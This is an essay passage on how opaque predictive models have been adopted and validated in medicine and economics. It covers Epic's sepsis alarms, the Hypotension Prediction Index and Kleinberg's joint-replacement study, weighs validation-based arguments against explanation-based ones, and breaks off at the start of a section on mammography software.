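# Predictive models that cannot be fully explained, in medicine and economics: how their adoption has gone

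## What it means to use a method without an explanation

In a 2022 experiment, Gichoya and colleagues found that software trained on medical images could detect a patient's race from an X-ray, which trained professionals could not do. The software could still do this after the researchers accounted for body build, age and tissue density, and nobody knew which features of the images it was using (described in Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, *Critical Engagement*, 2025).

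A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate of something its user does not yet know. Many such models are opaque, meaning that their users cannot say why the model gives a particular output. Hospitals use opaque models to warn of illness and read scans, lenders to score borrowers, central banks to forecast, investors to trade, and public agencies to choose whom to help or audit. All of these users can eventually check the results, because the borrower repays or defaults and the patient recovers or does not, but it is much harder for them to check why the model produced them. Whether good results are enough is an old question in medicine and economics, and people in both fields had worked out answers before machine learning arrived.

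### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is the best-known reason a model cannot be fully explained. A deep neural network passes an image through many layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the labels on past images. The engineers know how they built the network and can inspect every number in it, but they cannot tell from those numbers why it classified one retina as diseased and another as healthy. If they repeat the training from different initial settings, they may get a different network.

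Even a simple model can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. The formula behind a commercial credit score might fit on a single page, but if the company that owns it does not publish it, neither the loan officer nor the applicant can see how the score is calculated. A court or regulator could end this kind of opacity simply by ordering the company to disclose the formula.

Often nobody knows the mechanism, the causal process in the world that links a model's inputs to the outcome it predicts. In a model of hospital readmissions that Bayati and colleagues published in 2014, the entry "cocaine test: negative" in a patient's record was associated with a higher chance of readmission. A doctor who learns this still does not know why the entry predicts readmission, and cannot use it to keep anyone out of hospital. Perhaps the result matters less than the decision to order the test.

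A remedy for one of these problems may leave the others in place, yet writers on "black boxes" often treat them as one. Publishing a formula removes only secrecy. An interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, removes complexity, but its inputs may still predict the outcome for reasons that nobody can give. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell published a well-known list of sources of opacity, which Lim and colleagues restate: concealment, users' lack of technical training, and a mismatch between machine-learning mathematics and human reasoning. The list omits unknown mechanisms, which may matter most in medicine and economics.

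### Fitting and testing a model

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tried to predict which older Americans would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after the operation gets the pain and little of the benefit. They took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. From insurance claims dated before the operation, they built 3,305 input variables covering age, sex, past illnesses and visits to doctors. The output was each patient's chance of dying between one and twelve months after the operation.

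To fit a model is to have a computer search for the weights on the inputs that make its errors on known cases small. The difficulty is that with thousands of inputs a computer can always find patterns that hold by luck in the old data and nowhere else. Machine-learning methods therefore add a penalty. In the general form that Kleinberg and colleagues give, the computer picks the rule f that minimises

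Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

where yᵢ is what happened to person i, f(xᵢ) is what the rule predicts for them, R(f) grows as the rule becomes more changeable (for a weighted sum, as the weights get larger), and λ sets how heavily to punish that. The data decide λ. The analyst splits the cases into, say, ten parts, fits the rule on nine, tries it on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and keeps the λ with the smallest error on the parts left out.

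The penalty deliberately distorts the weights to improve predictions. Suppose ordinary regression puts the weight of one input at 4, give or take 10. An economist who wants to know the input's true effect must report the 4 and its large uncertainty. Someone who only wants good predictions does better to shrink the weight towards zero, even though this gives the wrong answer to the economist's question. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a method tuned for prediction does not give very useful guarantees about the weights. Their own model was a penalised regression, which is much simpler than a neural network and can be written out as a long sum, but that does not justify reading its weights as causes of death.

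An out-of-sample test runs the finished model on data that the analyst did not use to fit it. In the joint study, these data came from 32,695 patients held back from the start. External validation is stricter because it uses people or places that played no part in building the model. The joint study had an out-of-sample test but no external validation, since the held-back patients came from the same programme and year as the rest.

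Three measures describe how a model performs once its user has fixed a threshold for raising an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. If a hospital had flagged the riskiest tenth of the joint patients, 24.2 percent of those flagged would have died in the period (the positive predictive value), against 4.2 percent of all patients. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 58 percent and a specificity of about 92 percent. A seller could therefore make the same alarm sound much better by quoting only its specificity than by quoting only its positive predictive value.

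Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients on a ward are ill, an alarm with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity detects 180 of them and raises 80 false alarms, so 69 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 10 are ill, it detects 9 and raises 99 false alarms, so 8 percent are correct.

The most widely quoted measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it is calculated without choosing a threshold for raising an alarm, it is handy for comparing models, but a nurse cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect on a shift.

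These measures assess a model's predictions, while a randomised trial tests whether using the model changes patients' outcomes. Investigators randomly assign patients or clinicians to care with or without the model, then compare the patients' outcomes. A model can do well on every measure above and still make no difference in a trial, because staff ignore it, because they already knew what it predicted, or because no treatment exists for what it finds.

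### Aspirin, lithium and the case for testing

Doctors relied on unexplained methods long before they had computers. They treated pain with aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to steady mood for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend opaque models.

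London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why an arch will bear a load, because engineers know nearly all the causes at work in an arch. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there, even though their developers relied on theories of disease and drug action. Some plausible theories have led to treatments that harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In the trial, those who took them had more cancer and more deaths, and the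 investigators stopped it early.

In medicine, careful tests are often more reliable than theory, and London concludes that a doctor may rely on an accurate model without knowing the mechanism, provided that someone has tested it on the task it will be used for. He adds that experienced clinicians are opaque too. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, nobody can inspect how much weight the doctor gives each factor. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for the patients they fail.

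Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View and argues that it is inadequate when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He borrows the example of an opaque model that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but can't tell her why this option is better than the others. Holm's objection seems right about what she needs in order to choose, but it doesn't show that the ranking is less accurate. He also accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a validated model.

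The more damaging objection is to the drug analogy itself. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the data it was trained on and on the habits of the place that uses it, such as which tests the staff order, how they fill in records, and whom they treat first. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted death from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The records were correct, but asthmatic patients had survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The same prediction would be wrong in a hospital without that practice, and in any hospital a doctor who took it as a reason to send asthmatic patients home would put them in danger.

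Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, uses "generalization uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether a device will produce accurate outputs in practice. He cites a 2025 study by Branden Lee and colleagues, who found that recalls were more common among AI medical devices that lacked validation.

London reasonably replies that patients in the clinic also differ from patients in trials, so doctors already prescribe drugs to people whose ages and combinations of illness no trial covered. Regulators approve drugs for specific conditions, and they could likewise restrict a model to the decisions for which it has been shown to be accurate. He asks for tests on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, prospective trials against standard care, and regular audits after adoption. On the asthma case, he argues that the network correctly predicted who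 dies given the care that hospitals now provide, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care.

The reply preserves the principle but makes it expensive to follow because, unlike an approved drug, a model needs new evidence whenever the patients or the practices around it change. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (2025) examines the proposal to base standards for machine learning on those for bringing treatments into the clinic. In practice, many devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved lack robust evaluations of clinical performance, as Coleman notes. London's argument applies only to models that have passed such tests. It also leaves an objection from advocates of interpretable models, who would answer that a doctor reading a simple model might have spotted the asthma rule before any patient was harmed.

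### Predictions and causes in economics

Economists had a version of this dispute about their own theories. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the things it was designed to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection to it. His standard example of a useful fiction is perfect competition, a market in which no single buyer or seller can affect the price. The philosopher Roderick Long has criticised the essay, and Friedman's son David, in *Economic Methodology*, interprets Long as saying that the method is "blind curve fitting". David Friedman points out that an infinite number of curves will fit any body of data, so researchers need some other basis for choosing among them. Chicago school economists used economic theory. Machine learning researchers use a penalty on complexity and test their models on held-back data,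 which is why a skilled forecaster today can do without a theory of what is being forecast.

Friedman's test has a limit much like London's, since a theory's success is evidence only about the kind of case in which it has succeeded. In 1976 Robert Lucas showed how easily a government can go beyond those cases by changing its policy. The large statistical models of the day consisted of relations fitted to past behaviour. People's behaviour depends partly on the policies they expect, so a government that changes its policy also changes the behaviour, and the fitted relations no longer hold. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. The curve described the past accurately, when nobody was trying to exploit it. But if a central bank accepts more inflation in exchange for more jobs, workers and firms come to expect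 the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

If Lucas's objection applied to every decision, opaque models would be of little use to governments. Kleinberg and colleagues set out when it does and when it does not. Let X₀ be the choice, Y the outcome that matters, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the choice is then

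dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct value of the choice, which depends on Y. The second is the value that comes from changing Y. The paper's example is a person who sees clouds and a ruler who faces a drought. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the person deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast. A rain dance has no direct value, so the first term is zero and the ruler needs to know whether dances cause rain. Similarly, a central bank that raises inflation to create jobs needs to know whether inflation creates them.

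Deciding on a joint replacement is much like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because both depend mainly on a prediction. The surgeon wants to know whether the patient will live long enough to benefit, and why the patient might die hardly matters. "Prediction Policy Problems" gives two death rates for the riskiest 1 percent of patients in the held-back group, 43.5 percent in its results table and 56 percent in its text. The table is more likely to be right, since at that rate these patients would account for about a tenth of all the deaths, which is the share the paper reports. The paper then simulates a policy of giving operations to eligible patients of middling risk instead of the riskiest tenth. The policy would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. That is between three and four people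 kept waiting for every futile operation averted. A model with a better AUROC would reduce that number, but an explanation of its predictions would not. These figures come from a simulation on old records, and the paper acknowledges that some of the operations may have been emergencies, for instance after a fracture, where no one had a choice to make.

Later estimates have been higher still. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the public benefit of prediction tools per dollar of net government cost in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. The result was infinite in each field because the tool paid for itself. They conclude that this supports more development and careful evaluation, but does not by itself justify wider use.

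The line between the two kinds of decision is also less stable than the umbrella example suggests. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but doctors, borrowers and taxpayers may well change their behaviour in response to a score. If Medicare began to refuse operations because of a risk score, surgeons would have a reason to record their patients' illnesses differently, and the score would become a less accurate measure of risk. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, by Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and others (presented on a statistics blog by co-author Jessica, 2025), argues more generally that an organisation in effect changes its policy when it starts using a prediction system, because the people who make decisions start to act differently.

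### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) argues that people build up a debt when they accept answers that work without trying to find out why they work. His model is drug discovery. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has a section on the mechanism of action, which states that the mechanism is unknown. Zittrain does not object to using such drugs, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving one for this reason. He worries about the total debt, now that machine learning has spread the practice from drugs to almost everything else.

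Zittrain expects reliance on unexplained answers to cause several kinds of problem. A user who does not know how a system works cannot tell how it will behave in an unusual case. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to any person, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Other researchers reversed the results of systems that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Systems can also interact in harmful ways. In 2011 the lowest asking price on Amazon for a used textbook about flies passed $1.7 million, because one seller's software set its price at 99.83 percent of a rival's while the rival's set its own at 127.059 percent of the first. Each full round raised both prices by about 27 percent. Both rules were simple, but neither seller had examined how they would work together. Zittrain is most concerned about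 a slower problem, which is that companies that hold the data may be content with answers, and the academics who would want to explain those answers may never see them. He proposes a public "balance sheet" of where society relies on unexplained answers, with data and algorithms held in escrow for researchers.

One of his arguments can be tested against the record of models in use. He says that a theory gives people advance warning because they can see it begin to fail. If he is right, opaque models should tend to fail late and by surprise, after a change in patients, prices or behaviour that their users had no reason to watch for, and outsiders with fresh data should often be the ones who discover the failure. If London is right, repeated testing should catch most of those failures early, even if nobody learns the mechanism, and serious harm should be concentrated where nobody tested the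 models.

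## Hospital alarms for sepsis and low blood pressure

Sepsis alarms are an early test of those two expectations, because hundreds of US hospitals installed the same opaque model before any outsider had published an evaluation of it. Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Antibiotics and fluids work best when doctors start them early, but early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and doctors often can't be sure of it until later.

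### From the patient's record to an alert

A sepsis alarm runs inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff enter test results, drugs and observations. The most widely used one comes from Epic Systems, which also sells the record software. About every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, an alert on the screen prompts a nurse or doctor to consider treating for sepsis. Many hospitals then mute further alerts for that patient for some hours. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis.

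To test such a model, researchers must decide afterwards which patients had sepsis, and no single laboratory test can confirm this. Many use the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function at about the same time. Researchers infer the suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and for a culture (a test for microbes in blood or another fluid), so the definition depends partly on what doctors did. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated does not count as a case, so a study using these criteria cannot show whether the alarm would have found that patient.

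### Version 1

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, built on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. It was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a risk and is closely related to the method Kleinberg and colleagues used for joint replacements. A person could have followed the calculation from input to output, but the model was proprietary. Hospitals had no published formula or test, only Epic's own information sheet, which gave an AUROC (the chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it) of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

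That year Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they described as the first independent validation. Across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent), and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67 percent). Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alarm could have helped.

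Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It also said that customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and that the 183 patients were exactly the kind it was meant to find. The last point is fair, although it leaves out the false alarms raised in finding them. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than the two thirds of cases the model already missed.

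Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. He explained in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. The billing code was a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for the illness. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. As a result, the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis and when they would do so.

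Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them may therefore raise the patient's score and set off an alarm for a condition the doctor already suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act. They took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and calculated the AUROC over shorter and shorter stretches of each septic patient's record. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped the scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect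 sepsis). In 85 percent of the septic stays, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

Part of that fall occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51. The smaller fall is consistent with the researchers' hypothesis about antibiotics, but they did not rebuild Epic's model without antibiotics to test it.

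Later tests at other hospitals gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's range. Two of the studies used Michigan patients from overlapping years, so the pool probably counts some people twice, but nine other hospitals supplied most of the data. The AUROC at those nine ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it was lower where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so version 1 performed worst at the hospitals with the most use for a sepsis alarm.

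Outsiders with new data discovered the weakness, as one would expect from Zittrain's argument. But a later change in patients or practice doesn't seem to have caused it, because the Michigan data begin in the year the model was released. An ordinary validation at a single hospital was enough to find it, which is closer to London's view that the danger lies in skipping the tests. The researchers established the poor accuracy without the formula, though publishing it would have let anyone notice the antibiotics in it and might have saved some time.

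### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree runs a patient's data through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain level, and ends in a number. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. A person can follow one tree but not the sum of them all, so version 2 is opaque because it is complex as well as proprietary. Epic trained it with sepsis defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes, and a health system can retrain it on its own past patients.

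Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each just switched to a locally retrained version 2 of the model. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60 percent of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
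|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. If Michigan had used Emory's alarm threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its septic patients, and no one could have known this from the score alone.

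Version 1 ran silently in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7 and 14 percent of its alarms were correct. Version 2 did better on every measure, at every threshold and at every site. So the model that a person could in principle have read was the worse one, and a hospital that insisted on it would have had roughly half as many correct alarms for the same number of alerts. The trees can't be credited with the whole gain, because Epic changed the method and the target at the same time and added local retraining. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without retraining at three hospitals around Boston and still found an AUROC of 0.86, which suggests that retraining was not the main cause. Nobody has measured how much of the gain came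 from the trees and how much from the better target.

The new version's scores could still reflect what doctors already suspected. Wong and colleagues checked by counting only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The group ran the model silently so that its alerts could not influence anyone. The AUROC was 0.89 overall. It stayed high when they removed the scores that followed an order for a blood culture or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they removed those that followed a lactate order.

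Dutta and colleagues nevertheless report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. In support of this, another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis. It summarises what share of alarms are correct across all thresholds. It also rises when cases become more common, so the lactate analysis may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing of the scores. Even so, 0.75 before a lactate order is far better than version 1's score at Michigan before doctors had acted.

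The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track the disease. The model performed worst among the sickest patients. For sepsis within the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

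### Counting the false alarms

Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan but produced many false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 4.1 percent of encounters there, so 10,000 encounters would include 410 with sepsis and 9,590 without.

True alarms: 410 × 0.60 = 246

False alarms: 9,590 × (1 − 0.83) ≈ 1,630

Share of alarms that are correct: 246 ÷ (246 + 1,630) ≈ 13 percent

Staff would check between seven and eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis, and the alarm would still miss 164 septic patients. Wong and colleagues left out the 30.1 percent of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria within the first hour, when version 2 gives no reliable score to a patient who has not yet had a complete blood count. If those patients are included, the alarm catches about 42 percent of all cases instead of 60. Doctors were probably already treating many of them, so an alarm would have added little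 for those patients.

This count treats each hospital stay as one event, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or nearly 500 over a five-day stay. Researchers usually keep only one score per stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look more accurate than it is. For a patient who became septic, they had taken the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier did not count. For everyone else, they had taken the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short, which left little time for false alarms.

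The researchers then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. Their explanation is that a patient who will later develop sepsis often sets off a false alarm soon after arrival, and the muting then hides the useful alert.

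The paper is a preprint, and its result is an outlier. Counting each score separately, Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for the next eight. Both groups tested retrained versions, which may explain part of the gap. Averaging hour by hour may explain another part, because a model then gets no credit for predicting that the first hours in hospital are the most dangerous. But the point about muting applies to any alarm of this kind, and a hospital could easily check it on its own records.

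The harm from a false alarm depends on how staff respond. A quick check by a nurse takes little time, but unneeded antibiotics can cause harm, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop checking. Dutta and colleagues found that the model was worth using only where false alarms did little harm. No more than half of its alarms were correct at any threshold.

### Whether the alarms save lives

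Few researchers have tested whether patients fare better with an alarm, rather than only whether the alarm is accurate. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured what happened to patients or their care after a hospital switched the alarm on. Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model from Duke University's health system, is a typical case. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. This is impressive evidence that a complex model can remain accurate outside the health system that built it, but it does not show whether patients at those four departments would have been treated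 sooner.

The best-known study of survival, by Adams and colleagues (2022), followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at five hospitals. It analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than where they did not. The study compares prompt with slow responses to an alert, not care with and without alerts. Prompt responses may also be more common when other things help patients survive, such as a well-staffed shift or an easily recognised case.

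COMPOSER, a deep neural network from the University of California San Diego, returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data look unlike anything in its training set. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this feature, which bears on Zittrain's worry about unusual cases. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 septic patients from before and after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER. In-hospital deaths from sepsis were 17 percent lower afterwards in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. But the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when much else changed in hospitals, including the course of the pandemic.

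Before-and-after studies of sepsis can also mislead because staff made more alert by an alarm may diagnose milder cases that they would previously have missed. The death rate among patients labelled septic then falls even if no lives have been saved. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which reported 44 percent lower odds of death after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model.

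Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but the ones that tested alarms in emergency departments were small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, includes two of these trials. In a US trial with 598 septic patients, an early warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The trial could not separate the effect of the flag from that of involving the pharmacist. In a Thai trial with 574 patients, a machine-learning alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, although the median wait fell by only four minutes.

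The largest randomised trial tested a rule that needs no machine learning. SCREEN, which ran in Saudi Arabia, used the quick sequential organ failure assessment, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and counts two out of three as a warning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the design. The investigators switched the alert on in five more of the 45 wards every two months, in random order, until all had it. Before a ward's alert was switched on, the software worked it out for each patient but hid it from staff. Once visible, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a doctor each had to acknowledge it. Arabi and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in December 2024 that, among some 60,000 patients, the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower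 with the alert, after adjustment.

The adjustment matters because wards with the alert were on average observed later than wards without it, and the trial began in October 2019. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* records that some of the wards took in patients with COVID-19 during the trial. SCREEN is still stronger evidence than exists for TREWS or COMPOSER. It doesn't show that the simple rule predicts better than a complex model, and the rule probably predicts worse, since the Thai model ranked patients significantly more accurately than the same rule. SCREEN suggests that a crude alarm can save lives if the right people have to respond to it. A trial would have to compare the two directly to show whether a more accurate and more opaque alarm would save more.

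### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Low blood pressure during surgery is a narrower problem than sepsis, with a much clearer target. Anaesthetists usually try to keep the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, above 65 millimetres of mercury, because patients who spend time below that level more often suffer kidney and heart damage. The US device company Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn anaesthetists some minutes before pressure falls below that level. The index analyses the pressure wave from a thin tube in the patient's artery and displays a number from 0 to 100, with an alarm at 85.

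Hatib and colleagues (2018) described how the company built the low blood pressure alarm. They computed thousands of features of the pressure wave, such as the steepness of its rise, and fitted a logistic regression to recordings from 1,334 patients. In a separate group of 204 patients, the model predicted episodes of low blood pressure 15 minutes ahead with a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 87 percent. The case for adopting the alarm was based on these results rather than on an explanation of why the wave changes before the pressure drops.

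Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) found a flaw in how the developers had chosen their examples. The developers took examples of danger from moments shortly before an episode of low blood pressure, whatever the pressure was at the time, but took examples of safety only from calm stretches with the pressure above 75. The data therefore left out patients who stayed at 70 without an episode, and every reading between 65 and 75 came from someone about to have one. A model can score very well on such data by predicting an episode whenever the pressure is below 75. The selection thus trains the model to follow the current pressure. It also makes the model look more accurate in the test than it would be in use, because many patients in a real operating theatre stay at 70 without harm.

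If they are right, an anaesthetist could do as well by setting an ordinary pressure alarm a little above 65. Mulder and colleagues (2024) tested this during non-cardiac surgery and found that a simple pressure threshold predicted low pressure as well as the index did. Davies and colleagues (2024), who included employees of the company, replied by reanalysing recordings from about 2,000 patients in the order an anaesthetist would encounter them, without leaving out the middle range. The AUROC stayed above 0.9. This rebuts the criticism that the index is inaccurate, but current pressure is itself a good predictor of pressure a few minutes later, so one would expect a high AUROC even if the index added no information beyond current pressure.

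Trials disagree on whether using the index reduces low blood pressure. Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) randomised 68 patients in Amsterdam, and those whose anaesthetists used the index with a treatment protocol spent a median of 8 minutes with low pressure, compared with 33 minutes under standard care. Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) randomised 214 patients in the United States and found no difference, perhaps because their comparison group already had much less low pressure than the one in Amsterdam. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025) studied more than 900 patients having abdominal surgery in Spain and found no significant reduction in moderate or severe kidney injury when anaesthetists used the index. None of the three trials compared the index with an ordinary alarm set at 70 or 75, so we can't tell from them whether its analysis of the pressure wave adds anything to the pressure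 reading already on the monitor.

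## Image-reading software in breast cancer screening

Clinics have twice adopted software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In the 2000s, US clinics bought the first kind, computer-aided detection, based on small tests, and large studies later found no benefit. The second kind uses neural networks. One such product has been tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, a larger trial than any of the hospital alarms had.

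### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection in 1998, after promising results in studies where radiologists read sets of test images. The software marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Few clinics used it until Medicare began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and it eventually cost more than $400 million a year.

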